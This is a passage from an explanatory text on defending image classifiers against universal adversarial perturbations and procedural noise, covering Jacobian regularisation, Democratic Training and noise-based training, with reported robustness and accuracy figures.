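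*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) tested Jacobian regularisation on LeNet, a small early convolutional network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the method made the network up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining its performance on clean images. It adds no filter for an attacker to bypass, but an attacker with the weights could compute a new perturbation for the regularised network.

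These results are weak evidence about procedural noise on photographs, because the experiments used only optimised patterns and MNIST networks mostly resist regular textures anyway, as Tsuzuku and Sato found with sine waves. A follow-up paper, *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, 2022), combined the method with ensembles of networks.

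### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues started from the observation that targeted universal perturbations let a few features dominate a network's deep layers. They measured this with entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are a layer's activations, rescaled so that they are positive and add up to 1, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

The entropy of a layer's activations is highest when all neurons are equally active and lowest when a single one dominates. In a late layer of ResNet-50, it was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for images with a targeted universal perturbation.

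Their method, Democratic Training, repairs an existing network using at most 5% of the training images. It repeats two steps:

1. It perturbs each clean image by gradient steps that lower the entropy of a late layer.
2. It trains the network to label both the clean and the perturbed version correctly.

The method works without computing any universal perturbations. Across seven networks, it reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. A repair took 19 minutes on average. In the same comparison, TRADES reduced the success rate to a similar 2.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

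Sun and colleagues also let the attacker adapt. When they computed new patterns on six repaired networks, the average success rate rose to 23.6%, with a range of 5.8% to 40.9%. In a separate test, they designed patterns for the original networks that kept the entropy high, and fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded on ResNet-50 after the repair. An attacker who computed entropy-preserving patterns on the repaired network might do better than either test suggests.

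Sun and colleagues didn't test procedural noise. Procedural noise usually causes errors spread over many labels, so their results for untargeted patterns are more relevant than those for targeted ones. Democratic Training reduced the average fool ratio of untargeted patterns from 90.7% to 30.0%, but on VGG-19 they still changed 55.9% of labels. Untargeted patterns also didn't clearly lower the entropy on VGG-19. If Perlin and Gabor noise don't lower it either, the method would be training the model to counter an effect that the noise doesn't have.

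### Training on the noise itself

The most direct defence is to add procedural noise to the training images. Tang and colleagues did this with Perlin noise and found that the network became more resistant to it, but left open how to defend against other kinds of procedural noise.

Training on precomputed universal patterns doesn't always protect a network, even against attacks of the same kind. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ten such patterns aimed at the attacker's target label. Targeted attacks still succeeded on 22.3% of images, and the networks labelled fewer than half of the perturbed images correctly.

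An experiment by Yin and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog effect in a standard robustness test. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on the fog effect.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
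| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The training reduced accuracy at every severity, even though it made the network more resistant to individual low-frequency waves. Evidently, two disturbances with the same frequency content can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues suspect the cause is that the network depends on low frequencies and can't ignore them as easily as high ones. Training on broad Gabor stripes could have the same problem.

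Training on a wider variety of distortions transferred better. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of a set of image distortions and tested them on the one left out. This raised accuracy from 82% to 90% for reduced contrast and from 73% to 94% for Gaussian blur, compared with ordinary training. But the networks tested on Gaussian blur had already been trained on three other kinds of blur. Training on Perlin noise might similarly help against Simplex noise, its close relative, but not much against Worley noise, whose cells and creases look quite different.
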